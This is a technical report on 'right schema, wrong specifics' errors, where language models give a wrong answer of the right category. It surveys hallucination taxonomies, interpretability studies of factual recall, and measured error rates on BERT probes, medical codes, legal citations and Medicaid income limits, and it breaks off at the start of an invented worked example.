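# Right Schema, Wrong Specifics: A Failure Pattern in Language Models

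## What the error is, and how a language model recalls a fact

Large language models are programs that continue a text one piece at a time, and people use them, among other things, to look up facts. When a model gets a fact wrong, the way it misses can vary a good deal. Take the question "In which city was Marie Curie born?", to which the answer is Warsaw, and four replies that fail to give it:

- "Kraków", which is a city, but the wrong one.
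- "Radium", which has plenty to do with Curie and is not a city.
- "4 July 1934", the date of Curie's death, which is true of Curie and answers some other question.
- "I don't know", which makes no claim about Curie at all.

A question indicates the *schema* of its answer, which is the relation in question and the category or format of a fitting answer. The question about Curie asks for a birthplace, and specifically a city. The *specific* is the particular entity, number, date or identifier that fills the schema, in this case Warsaw. A *right-schema error* is a wrong answer that has the category and format the question asks for, such as "Kraków". "Radium" and the death date have the wrong schema. "I don't know" offers no specific, so whether to count it as a failure depends on whether the model could have produced "Warsaw".

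Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A right-schema error keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object with another of the same category. Replacements vary in how closely they relate to the subject. "Paris", where Curie spent most of her working life, and "Lima" would both be right-schema errors, but they probably arise in different ways.

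A model may also reply with a Polish-sounding town that does not exist. This is still a right-schema error, because the reply looks like a city. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) distinguish an "Entity" error, where changing a single entity can make the sentence true, from an "Invented" error, which involves an entity that does not exist. One good reference is usually enough to rule out Kraków, but showing that a town does not exist requires checking several.

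With dates and numbers this distinction mostly disappears, because nearly any day and month is a real date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday as day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers are in the requested format, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model never answered "I don't know", although the prompt allowed it to.

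### What other researchers call it

"Right schema, wrong specifics" is a description, not an established technical term. The usual word for false output is *hallucination*, which covers far more than this error. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide it into factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucination, where it conflicts with the prompt or with itself. The subtype closest to the right-schema error is *entity-error hallucination*, a form of factuality hallucination. Their example is a model that names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone instead of Alexander Graham Bell. Edison belongs to the right category, but their definition does not require that of the wrong entity.

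Other taxonomies divide errors differently, which matters when comparing results. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) formally represents a statement as a predicate, some entities and optional attributes such as dates and quantities. A statement with an entity-level error has the same predicate and attributes as the reference statement but differs in at least one entity. One with a relation-level error has the right entities but differs in the predicate or an attribute. Under a strict reading, a wrong birth date is therefore a relation-level error, whereas *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) and Mishra and colleagues list wrong dates under entity errors. This report groups a wrong date with a wrong city, since both fill the schema with a wrong specific.

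Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, separate a "factual recall error" from a "fabricated entity", which seems to be the difference between giving a real but wrong answer and inventing one. Their example of a factual recall error is a reply that lists TF-IDF among pre-trained language models. TF-IDF is a real word-counting formula used to process text, but it is not a pre-trained model. Whether it belongs to the right category depends on how narrowly the category is defined, and the taxonomies do not settle this. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, also distinguishes incorrect factual values from invented content, and it labels stretches of text because a single response may contain both. The review *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) seems right to treat the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers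 are still working out their categories.

*Confabulation* has two meanings. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, uses the word for any false content that a system presents confidently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This narrower sense is still in use, for instance in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a right-schema error and a confabulation in both senses. A model that answers "Kraków" every time also makes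 a right-schema error, but not a confabulation in the narrow sense.

### From tokens to an answer

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so that "Washington" may begin with the token "Wash". Many of the experiments on recall look only at the first token of the answer. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the arrangement that nearly all current models share. Every position in the text has a running state, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to this state instead of overwriting it:

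new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. Each head computes how strongly a position should draw on each earlier position, then copies over a transformed mixture of the information there. *Feed-forward layers*, or *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers, work on one position at a time. Researchers often think of them as a memory that adds stored content when certain patterns appear in the state.

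Most language models run from left to right, so a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. In the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the city of", the model computes the state at "Curie" without access to "was born in", so that state cannot be specific to birthplaces. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with diffusion language models, which can use context on both sides of a word. In those models, the first attention layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's state. Nearly everything that follows concerns left-to-right models.

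The model computes its next token at the last position of the prompt, called the *final-token position*. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, a last step converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

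Suppose that only three tokens are possible after the prompt about Curie, with logits of 5 for "Warsaw", 4 for "Kraków" and 1 for "radium". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The two cities share almost 99% of the probability, so the answer is almost certain to be a city, but which city is much less certain. If the logit for "Warsaw" fell by a little more than one, "Kraków" would become the most likely answer and "radium" would still be very unlikely. *Entropy* measures how spread out such a distribution is, and is the sum of −p log p over the options. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.93 bits in this example, compared with 0 for complete certainty and 1.58 for three equally likely tokens. Entropy does not distinguish uncertainty between two cities from uncertainty between a city and a chemical element.

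### The three-step account of recall

The usual starting point for how a model gets from "Marie Curie" to "Warsaw" is an account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied *factual recall*, in which a model produces the object of a fact from its weights, with no source in the prompt. Their models were GPT-2 in its version with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and they used about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple". Recall then runs as follows:

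1. In the early layers, the model enriches the state at the last token of the subject, so that it encodes many things associated with Beats Music at once.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final-token position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position draw on the enriched subject and extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

Much of the evidence comes from blocking attention. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final position before the subject does. The order was the same whether the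 subject came early or late in the sentence.

To see what the subject's state contains, they converted it into vocabulary tokens as if it were the model's final state, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share climbed to nearly 50% in the later layers. Switching off a run of early MLP layers cut it by about 88%, and switching off attention cut it by less than 30%, which is why the account credits enrichment to the MLPs. One of their examples is suggestive for the present topic. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", and also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". That is, the wrong country and the wrong capital sit close to the right ones in the very state from which the model will extract its answer. (This does not show that the model would ever answer "Bangkok".)

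For the extraction step, they checked whether the output of an attention layer, converted in the same way, already had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2. The figure dropped to 30.2% when they blocked the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked the relation's tokens. When they gave the later attention layers a copy of the subject's state from an early layer, before enrichment was complete, extraction fell by up to half. Using early copies of the other positions reduced it less. This suggests that attention needs the subject's state to be enriched first, and does not simply pick up an answer that was there from the beginning.

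This evidence has two important limits. Converting intermediate states into tokens is only an approximation, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. A right-schema error might arise because enrichment never loads "Warsaw", or because it loads several cities and extraction promotes the wrong one. But these possibilities are extrapolations from successful recall, and the experiments do not test them.

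### What later work changed

Much of the later work relies on *activation patching*, in which researchers insert an internal state from one run of a model into another run to see what it causes. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) has a clear example. A researcher runs the model on a prompt for the capital of France and, at one layer, replaces the state at the final-token position with the state from a prompt for the capital of Japan. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the state at that layer carries the particular answer. If the replacement comes from a prompt for the language of France and the output becomes "French", the state carries the relation. Agarwal found that the relation starts to determine the output several layers before the entity does, which supports the order in the three-step account with a different method and newer models.

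Where the enrichment happens depends on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier kinds of experiment on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers contributed most, as in the original findings. In the Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs.

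*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) challenges the idea that a model retrieves a fact at a single place. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's state through a few chosen layers and filled the remaining ones with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the remaining layers weren't needed. Across 2,000 facts per model, the model had processed the subject enough to answer correctly by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, on average. This nearly always took several layers, but at least one layer in between could be skipped in a third of Llama's cases and over three quarters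 of Qwen's. For roughly 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers also worked. Hochman and colleagues could not say whether a model ever uses these alternative sets when researchers don't intervene.

Recall at the final position may add together several contributions, a result that *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) counts among the main refinements of the standard picture. For facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds two parallel routes from a date in the prompt to the answer, one through the subject's state and one directly to the final position. It describes recall as selection among competing facts instead of the retrieval of a single one. If that holds for ordinary facts too, a right-schema error might occur when the model selects a competing fact over the correct one,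 but the experiments covered only prompts with an explicit date.

The evidence still suggests that, at least in left-to-right models, information about the relation and information about the subject come together at the final position and dominate it at different times. But it doesn't let us identify a single place in the model where "Warsaw" should have been.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed as well. The effect does not always change much. When they ran the missing interventions on one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Still, a claim that a single component "causes" a wrong answer is weaker if no one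 has tested it while varying the others.

### Probes, features and detector scores

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal states, such as whether the answer it is about to give is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, emphasizes. Patching can partly address this limitation because it lets researchers change the state and observe the result.

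Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few parts drawn from a large set. Each part corresponds to a direction in the model's states, called a *feature*, which may stand for something a person can recognise, such as a city or an unfamiliar name.

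Researchers usually report how well a detector of wrong answers performs as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not measure what share of flagged answers are wrong, which also depends on how common errors are and on the threshold for flagging an answer.

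### When would this be a distinct failure?

Right-schema errors look alike, but nothing so far shows that they share a mechanism. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unhelpful to lump together hallucinations that have different mechanisms. A model's errors look much the same whether it is wrong at random, learned a common misconception from its training data, or gives a false answer because training rewarded it. "Kraków" could have any of these causes. It could depend strongly on what the model has stored about Curie (an *associated hallucination*), or mostly on the form of the question and hardly at all on that stored information (an *unassociated hallucination*).

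The pattern would have its *own cause* if some identifiable condition, in training or in the model's computation, produced wrong specifics while leaving the category intact in most cases of the pattern. The best evidence would be an experiment in which varying that condition changed the rate of right-schema errors but not the rate of other errors. If the answer "Kraków" can arise in several separate ways, each of which also leads to other kinds of error, then the pattern has no cause of its own.

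An *internal signature* of right-schema errors must distinguish them from correct answers and from other kinds of errors, such as answers in the wrong category. Suppose a probe finds that the model has settled on "city" before it answers "Kraków". This isn't a signature, because the model also settles on "city" before it correctly answers "Warsaw". A detector that only registers "probably wrong" can separate errors from correct answers, but it can't distinguish right-schema errors from other kinds.

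An intervention would count as the pattern's *own remedy* if it corrected the wrong specific, left the rest of the answer unchanged, and worked better on right-schema errors than on other mistakes. Training a model to decline more questions would not qualify, because it reduces false answers of every kind, along with some true ones. A method that works on only some right-schema errors would not qualify either. For example, comparing several sampled answers can reveal an error when the answers vary between Kraków and Lublin, but not when the model answers Kraków every time.

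The pattern could meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For instance, errors with different causes might share a signature that appears only late in the computation. The question is therefore whether right-schema errors share a cause, a signature or a remedy that other wrong answers lack, or whether several unrelated failures all produce answers in the right category.

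## How often wrong answers have the right category

A reply to "In which city was Marie Curie born?" is correct only if it names a city and, out of all cities, the right one. The probability of a correct answer therefore splits into two factors:

P(correct) = P(right category) × P(right entity, given right category)

Right-schema errors make up P(right category) − P(correct) of all answers, while errors of every kind make up 1 − P(correct). So the share of errors that are right-schema is

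(P(right category) − P(correct)) / (1 − P(correct))

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about birthplaces. It names a city 900 times, and 600 of those cities are correct. The first factor is 90%, the second is 600/900 or about 67%, and their product is 60%. Of the 400 errors, 300 are wrong cities, which gives a right-schema share of 75%. (The other 100 include any refusals, so leaving refusals out of the count would raise the share.)

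The 75% figure may only reflect that the category is easier to get right than the entity, rather than a specific failure when the model retrieves the entity. The wording of a question about Curie's birthplace is enough to suggest a city, but the model needs a fact about Curie to name Warsaw. A program that answered "Paris" to every question about a birthplace would have a right-schema share of 100%, even though it has no retrieval step that could fail.

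The share can also change while the model's ability to pick the right entity stays the same. If the model learned to name a city 990 times out of 1,000 and still picked the right one two thirds of the time, it would be correct 660 times, and 330 of its 340 errors (97%) would be right-schema. If it kept naming a city 900 times but picked the right one 90% of the time, only 90 of its 190 errors (47%) would be right-schema. Both changes make the model more accurate, but the first raises the share and the second lowers it.

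The figure also depends on how broad the category is. Suppose 700 of the 900 cities are in the right country. If the category is "city in the right country", only 100 of the 400 errors are right-schema, or 25%. If the category is "place", and 40 of the 100 other answers are countries or regions, then 340 of the 400 errors are right-schema, or 85%. The share can range from 0%, when the category contains only the correct answer, to 100%, when it contains everything, so it means little unless the category is given too.

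### BERT, with and without examples

In early experiments, most errors did not have the right category. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested a multilingual version of BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence, and sorted a sample of its outputs by type. In English, 19.89% were correct and 16.66% named a wrong entity, which makes wrong entities about 21% of the errors. More often the model repeated part of the subject, as when it answered that the footballer Malin Reuterwall plays with "the Reuterwall team", or produced an empty word such as "him". Another 7.14% of outputs were related concepts, for example "Germany" where the answer was the German town of Melsungen. The share would rise from 21% to about 30% if all of these counted as the right category, since a country and a town are both places.

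One of their examples of a wrong entity is "Austria maintains diplomatic relations with the United States". The reference list includes Italy, Russia and some other countries, but not the United States. The statement is true, so a correct answer was counted as a right-schema error because the list is incomplete.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, came closer to separating the two factors. They worked with the large English version of BERT and a standard collection of facts covering 41 relations, and they needed a way to determine the category of each relation's answers automatically. Their algorithm runs as follows:

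1. Collect all the correct objects of a relation in the dataset, such as every birthplace.
2. Look up each object in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and follow its "instance of" and "subclass of" links upwards. Chicago, for instance, is a big city, and a big city is a kind of city.
3. Order all the categories found in this way from the finest to the coarsest.
4. Choose the first one that covers more than 80% of the objects.

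In their example this gives "city", because "big city" covers too few of the objects. Under the threshold, almost a fifth of the correct answers can fall outside the category, so the decomposition holds only approximately for these categories.

Cao and colleagues then placed ten examples of the relation, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question, none of which contained the answer. Precision, here the percentage of questions for which BERT's top prediction was correct, rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. To find out where the gain came from, they looked at how BERT ranked the correct answer among candidates of its own category only. With the examples, this rank improved for 33.05% of the questions, stayed the same for 35.47% and got worse for 31.47%, which is close to what random reshuffling within the category would produce. The mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the correct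 answer always came first in its category, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494. So the gain came almost entirely from BERT finding the right category more often.

For questions about employers, adding the examples raised the share of answers that named a business by 99.22 percentage points, but raised precision by only 12.01 points. Since no correct answer became wrong, roughly 87% of these questions went from an answer that was not a business to the wrong business. Right-schema errors therefore went from almost none to the great majority of answers. The gap was smaller for citizenship, where the share of answers in the right category rose by 84.16 points and precision rose by 43.37.

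This evidence is dated. BERT isn't a left-to-right model, its answers here had to be single entries in its vocabulary, and its predictions depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the subject. Cao and colleagues expected generative models to work quite differently.

### Codes, citations and packages

Medical codes allow the same calculation for much newer models. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary of clinical concepts in which every concept has a numerical identifier, so it is easy to check whether a given identifier exists. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases marked, and asked for the code of each phrase. With "exists in the current US release" as the category, their results supply both factors, and the last column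 follows from the formula above:

| Model | Code exists | Correct, if it exists | Correct overall | Errors that are existing codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 52.4% | 45.3% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 34.8% | 29.8% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 48.1% | 38.8% | 68% |

Most of the errors, then, are real codes for the wrong concept. But the shares in the last column are probably somewhat too high. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy figures are biased in favour of their own company's commercial system, because it supplied many of the reference labels. Where such a label is questionable, a defensible code is counted as a right-schema error instead of as correct.

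If the category were loosened to "looks like a SNOMED code", many invented codes would also count as right-schema errors, like the Polish-sounding town that does not exist. Invented codes are much easier to catch than existing codes for the wrong concept, which no formatting rule would detect. The last digit of a SNOMED identifier is a check digit that must agree with the other digits, and nearly all the invented codes fail this test, so a few lines of software could remove most of them. For Opus 4.6, 34.47% of the distinct codes did not exist, and 34.07% broke the formatting rules. (The paper's conclusion puts such fabrications at about a third of the erroneous codes, which seems inconsistent with these figures.)

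GPT-5.2 also made the opposite kind of error, giving codes from the wrong vocabulary. For MCV, the average volume of red blood cells, it sometimes answered 787-2, which is a correct code for MCV in LOINC. The prompt had asked for a different vocabulary. At other times it answered 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour, so both the vocabulary and the concept were wrong.

In a further test, the models picked out the phrases themselves and then chose each code from five retrieved candidates. Invented codes nearly disappeared, falling to 0.003% of the output or less. But the best model's output overlapped with the reference annotations by only 14.56%, compared with 50.49% for a dictionary-based system trained on the same kind of data. This resembles the BERT result, in that guaranteeing the category was not enough to get the entity right. The comparison is loose, though,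 because the overlap score also drops when a model misses a phrase, and the correct code may not have been among the five candidates.

The number of errors found in legal citations depends on which part of the citation one checks. *Place Matters* (2025) compared three models on legal scenarios set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that did not exist. The remaining hallucinations either cited a non-existent passage within a law or summarised the law falsely. Checking only the titles of laws would therefore pass nearly every response, including one that cited a real statute with an invented section number. Similarly, checking a software registry can catch an invented package name, but not a real package that is wrong for the job.

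### Entity errors in hallucination datasets

Several hallucination datasets label entity errors, but they can provide a base rate only if the errors arose naturally. In many datasets, a model inserted the errors into correct texts on request, so the proportions of error types reflect the instructions.

Mishra and colleagues collected 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Of the errors that annotators found, 48.3% were entity errors and 14.1% involved invented entities. To create training data for their error detector, they had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into correct passages, and in that data each of the six error types makes up about 15%. Treating the training data as a sample of real behaviour would therefore underestimate entity errors by a factor of three.

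Even the natural figure doesn't measure the share of wrong answers that have the right category, because the definition of an entity error doesn't require the wrong entity to have the same category as the right one. The labels are also fairly noisy, since pairs of annotators agreed on the exact type of error only 60.3% of the time. Entity errors made up 48.6% of the errors for the smaller Llama model and 55.7% for the larger one, while invented entities fell from 17.4% to 9.5%, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

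*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) also studies natural errors. Crowd workers labeled 2,250 summaries of news articles, generated by the summarization models of the time, and found at least one factual error in 60% of them. Entity errors were one of the two most common classes in both article collections. Because the models had the article in their input, these are failures to reproduce a source rather than failures of factual recall. The entity class also includes sentences that swap who did what to whom, and it excludes most wrong dates and places, which count as errors of circumstance.

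The datasets with injected errors can be useful for testing a detector, but they cannot show how often a model makes this error unprompted. Abdaljalil and colleagues inserted one error per text and assigned its type at random to balance the types. Their Turkish and Hindi data contain fewer relation errors than the English data because many of the edits broke the grammar and annotators rejected them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce each type of error from thousands of correct outputs. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) used language models to alter selected spans of factual texts according to predefined strategies. The instructions for *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset about answers based on the output of software tools, require a changed value to be "the same type and plausible for the field", so every inserted error has the right schema if the generator follows them.

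Recent counts of natural errors are hard to compare with older ones. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, sorted 5,808 wrong answers into 13 types. Of these, 575 bound "an entity, statute, or event to the wrong identity or attribute", about 10%, far below the 48.3% that Mishra and colleagues found. But the benchmarks also test whether a model can apply what it knows, so models can fail in many other ways. In addition, 342 of the answers counted as wrong because of defective questions, such as ones with an incorrect answer key.

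In long texts, the main obstacle is deciding whether a claim is an error at all. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three model families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other websites. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, 30.5% were undecidable, and the sources refuted only about 1%. The undecidable claims could be obscure facts or plausible inventions, so an error rate for this kind of text depends almost entirely on how one counts them.

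### Current models on short factual questions

Short questions with a single answer avoid most of these problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a common test of what models can recall without tools. According to *Thomson* (2026), it has 1,000 questions, and each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the correct answer is another city, "Kraków" and "radium" are both graded as incorrect, so the published scores can't be used to work out what share of wrong answers have the right category.

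*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sorts its 2,104 difficult questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as people, dates and places, but this does not show how often a model answered with something of another type. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) instead divides errors by whether the model has stored the fact. It estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark, and attributes many of the remaining errors to failures of recall. This division does not show what category the wrong answers had either.

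In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) measured the error rate and the content of the wrong answers for a narrow set of facts. The questions concern Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which has different income limits in different states. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, as percentages of the federal poverty level. The models answered correctly 48–68% of the time for the limits for pregnant women and infants, but only 21–28% of the time for parents. These limits are obscure, and both models ran without tools and with little or no reasoning, so the error rates should not be taken as typical of everyday questions.

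Every response was in a readable format. With "a percentage" as the category, then, essentially all the errors were right-schema, and the share by itself contains no information. It becomes more interesting to ask where the wrong numbers might have come from. Feng asked each question twice and looked at the wrong answers that came out identical both times, leaving aside those that were right under another reporting convention. Across the three limits, they divide as follows:

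| What the wrong answer matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The same state's limit in an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| A standard federal figure | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

The order of the rows matters because each answer went into the first row that fit. For Oklahoma's limit for parents, Claude answered 41%, which is Iowa's current figure and was also Oklahoma's own figure in 2018. Feng counted it as outdated. Counting every match with another state as a mix-up between states would raise the number of mix-ups from 10 to 37 for Claude and from 25 to 47 for GPT. The strictest rule, which first looks for every number in the state's own records, would lower it to 8 for Claude and 15 for GPT.

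*GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) extended the Medicaid test to nine models. Among answers that came out the same both times, 981 were wrong, and accuracy ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 52.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the reference list held only the other states' current limits, 58.6% of these wrong answers matched only another state's limit. Adding the state's own older and related figures to the list lowered this share to 33.1%. A longer list does not always lower the share. In a similar analysis of French tax law, the share of errors that matched only another version of the law rose from 3.1% to 32.6% as the list grew, then fell to 21.4%.

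Some of the fall in the Medicaid figure was inevitable, because a longer list produces more coincidental matches. To estimate how much, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share then fell by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 25.48 for the real answers. The difference comes mainly from four models, including Claude and GPT. Of Claude's wrong answers, 77.4% matched some record for the state in question, compared with 19.0% after shuffling. Claude's errors clearly depended on which state it was asked about, though a match does not prove that the model drew on that record.

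Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6, by contrast, repeated one figure across many states, and their wrong answers matched the state's own records about as often as shuffled answers did. This suggests that many of Claude's errors are associated hallucinations and that those of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are mostly unassociated, although a count of right-schema errors would not distinguish between them.

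## Separate contributions to an answer's category and its identity

In the Medicaid test, Claude and Gemma 4 both gave percentages, but Claude's wrong answers depended on which state the question named, while Gemma 4's mostly didn't. This would make sense if a model gets the category of its answer mainly from the wording of the relation and the particular answer mainly from the subject. If these contributions are separate enough, the subject's contribution could be wrong or missing while the category stays right.

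Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something like this in correct recall. Many parts of the model each add to the right answer, and most of them also add to wrong answers. The right answer scores highest because the contributions overlap on it. Chughtai and colleagues call this *additive* recall. In the three-step account, by contrast, attention extracts the one attribute that fits the relation.

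### Splitting a logit by its source

Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. The step that turns the final state into logits is roughly linear, apart from a rescaling that one can treat as fixed. The logit of "basketball" is therefore approximately a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. *Direct logit attribution* calculates these contributions.

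The output of an attention head is itself a sum over the positions from which it draws information, so the calculation can go one step further:

contribution of a head to a token's logit = sum over positions of (attention weight on the position × transformed state at the position) · (output direction of the token)

The output direction of a token is the list of numbers by which the model multiplies its final state to get that token's logit. With the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the output direction of "basketball" can be used to measure how much of a head's support for that answer comes from the words "Michael Jordan" and how much from "plays the sport of". This measure includes only what the head adds to the logits directly, not what it passes on to later layers.

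Chughtai and colleagues wrote about a hundred prompts by hand, covering ten relations, and ran them mostly on the open model Pythia-2.8B. For each prompt they listed other things associated with the subject, such as "NBA" for Jordan. They also listed other possible answers to the question, such as "tennis" and "golf", any of which would be a right-schema error.

Words from both lists ranked high even when the model answered correctly. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first in the whole vocabulary, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. For the Colosseum, the order was "Italy", "Albania", then "Rome".

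### Subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs

For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues sorted the attention heads by where their support for the correct answer came from, averaged over the prompts with that relation:

- A *subject head* gets more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens.
- A *relation head* gets more than ten times as much from the relation's tokens as from the subject's.
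- A *mixed head* falls in between.

Subject heads read the enriched state at the subject and add much the same attributes whatever the question is. A head that adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan also adds it when the question is which country he is from. To see what such heads pick up, Chughtai and colleagues applied them directly to the states of various subjects. One sport head gave "tennis" for Roger Federer and no sport for Stephen Hawking. For Niels Bohr, who was Danish, one country head ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish". That head favored a wrong specific of the right category, though the rest of the model might outweigh its output.

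Relation heads promote a range of sports whoever the athlete is, and a range of countries whatever the landmark is. They favour some answers over others, but in much the same way for every subject. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average. For countries, one of their two measures dropped slightly.

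The category that a relation head promotes often fits the question only loosely. In the prompt about Jordan's sport, the most important relation head adds most to "games" and "roles", and it ranks "violin" slightly above "basketball". It seems to promote anything one can play.

The MLP layers at the final-token position act much like relation heads, but with broader categories. When the prompt asks for the capital of England, their combined output favours "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham" and "Belfast" without singling out the correct answer.

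Mixed heads contribute to both the answer's category and its identity. For Michael Jordan, the relation's tokens in one mixed head add 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The subject's tokens add 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which brings the totals to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games". The margin between two entities in a single head can also be narrow. For the country of the Taj Mahal, another mixed head adds 1.11 to "India" and 0.91 to "Pakistan".

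Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. The balance varies a lot between relations. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss, which is higher when the correct answer gets a lower probability, by 17% for athletes' sports and by 250% for landmarks' countries. Removing the mixed heads raised the loss for sports by 346%, so for that relation most of the information about the athlete probably comes through them.

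Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-to-one rule is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed heads is fuzzy. They also kept only facts for which the correct answer ranked among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first. Most of the answers were common words, such as the names of sports and countries.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the separation was weaker in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head in Pythia-6.9B drew only on the relation's tokens, yet it promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. This is possible because the word "sport" comes after "Michael Jordan" in the prompt, so the state at "sport" can already contain information about Jordan. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete.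 So in larger models, the relation's tokens can also carry information about the subject.

### An invented example: three athletes

Suppose that only four words can follow "plays the sport of". The relation adds 3.5 to the logit of "football", 3 each to "basketball" and "tennis", and nothing to "NBA". (All the numbers in this example are made up.) The question is about three basketball players:

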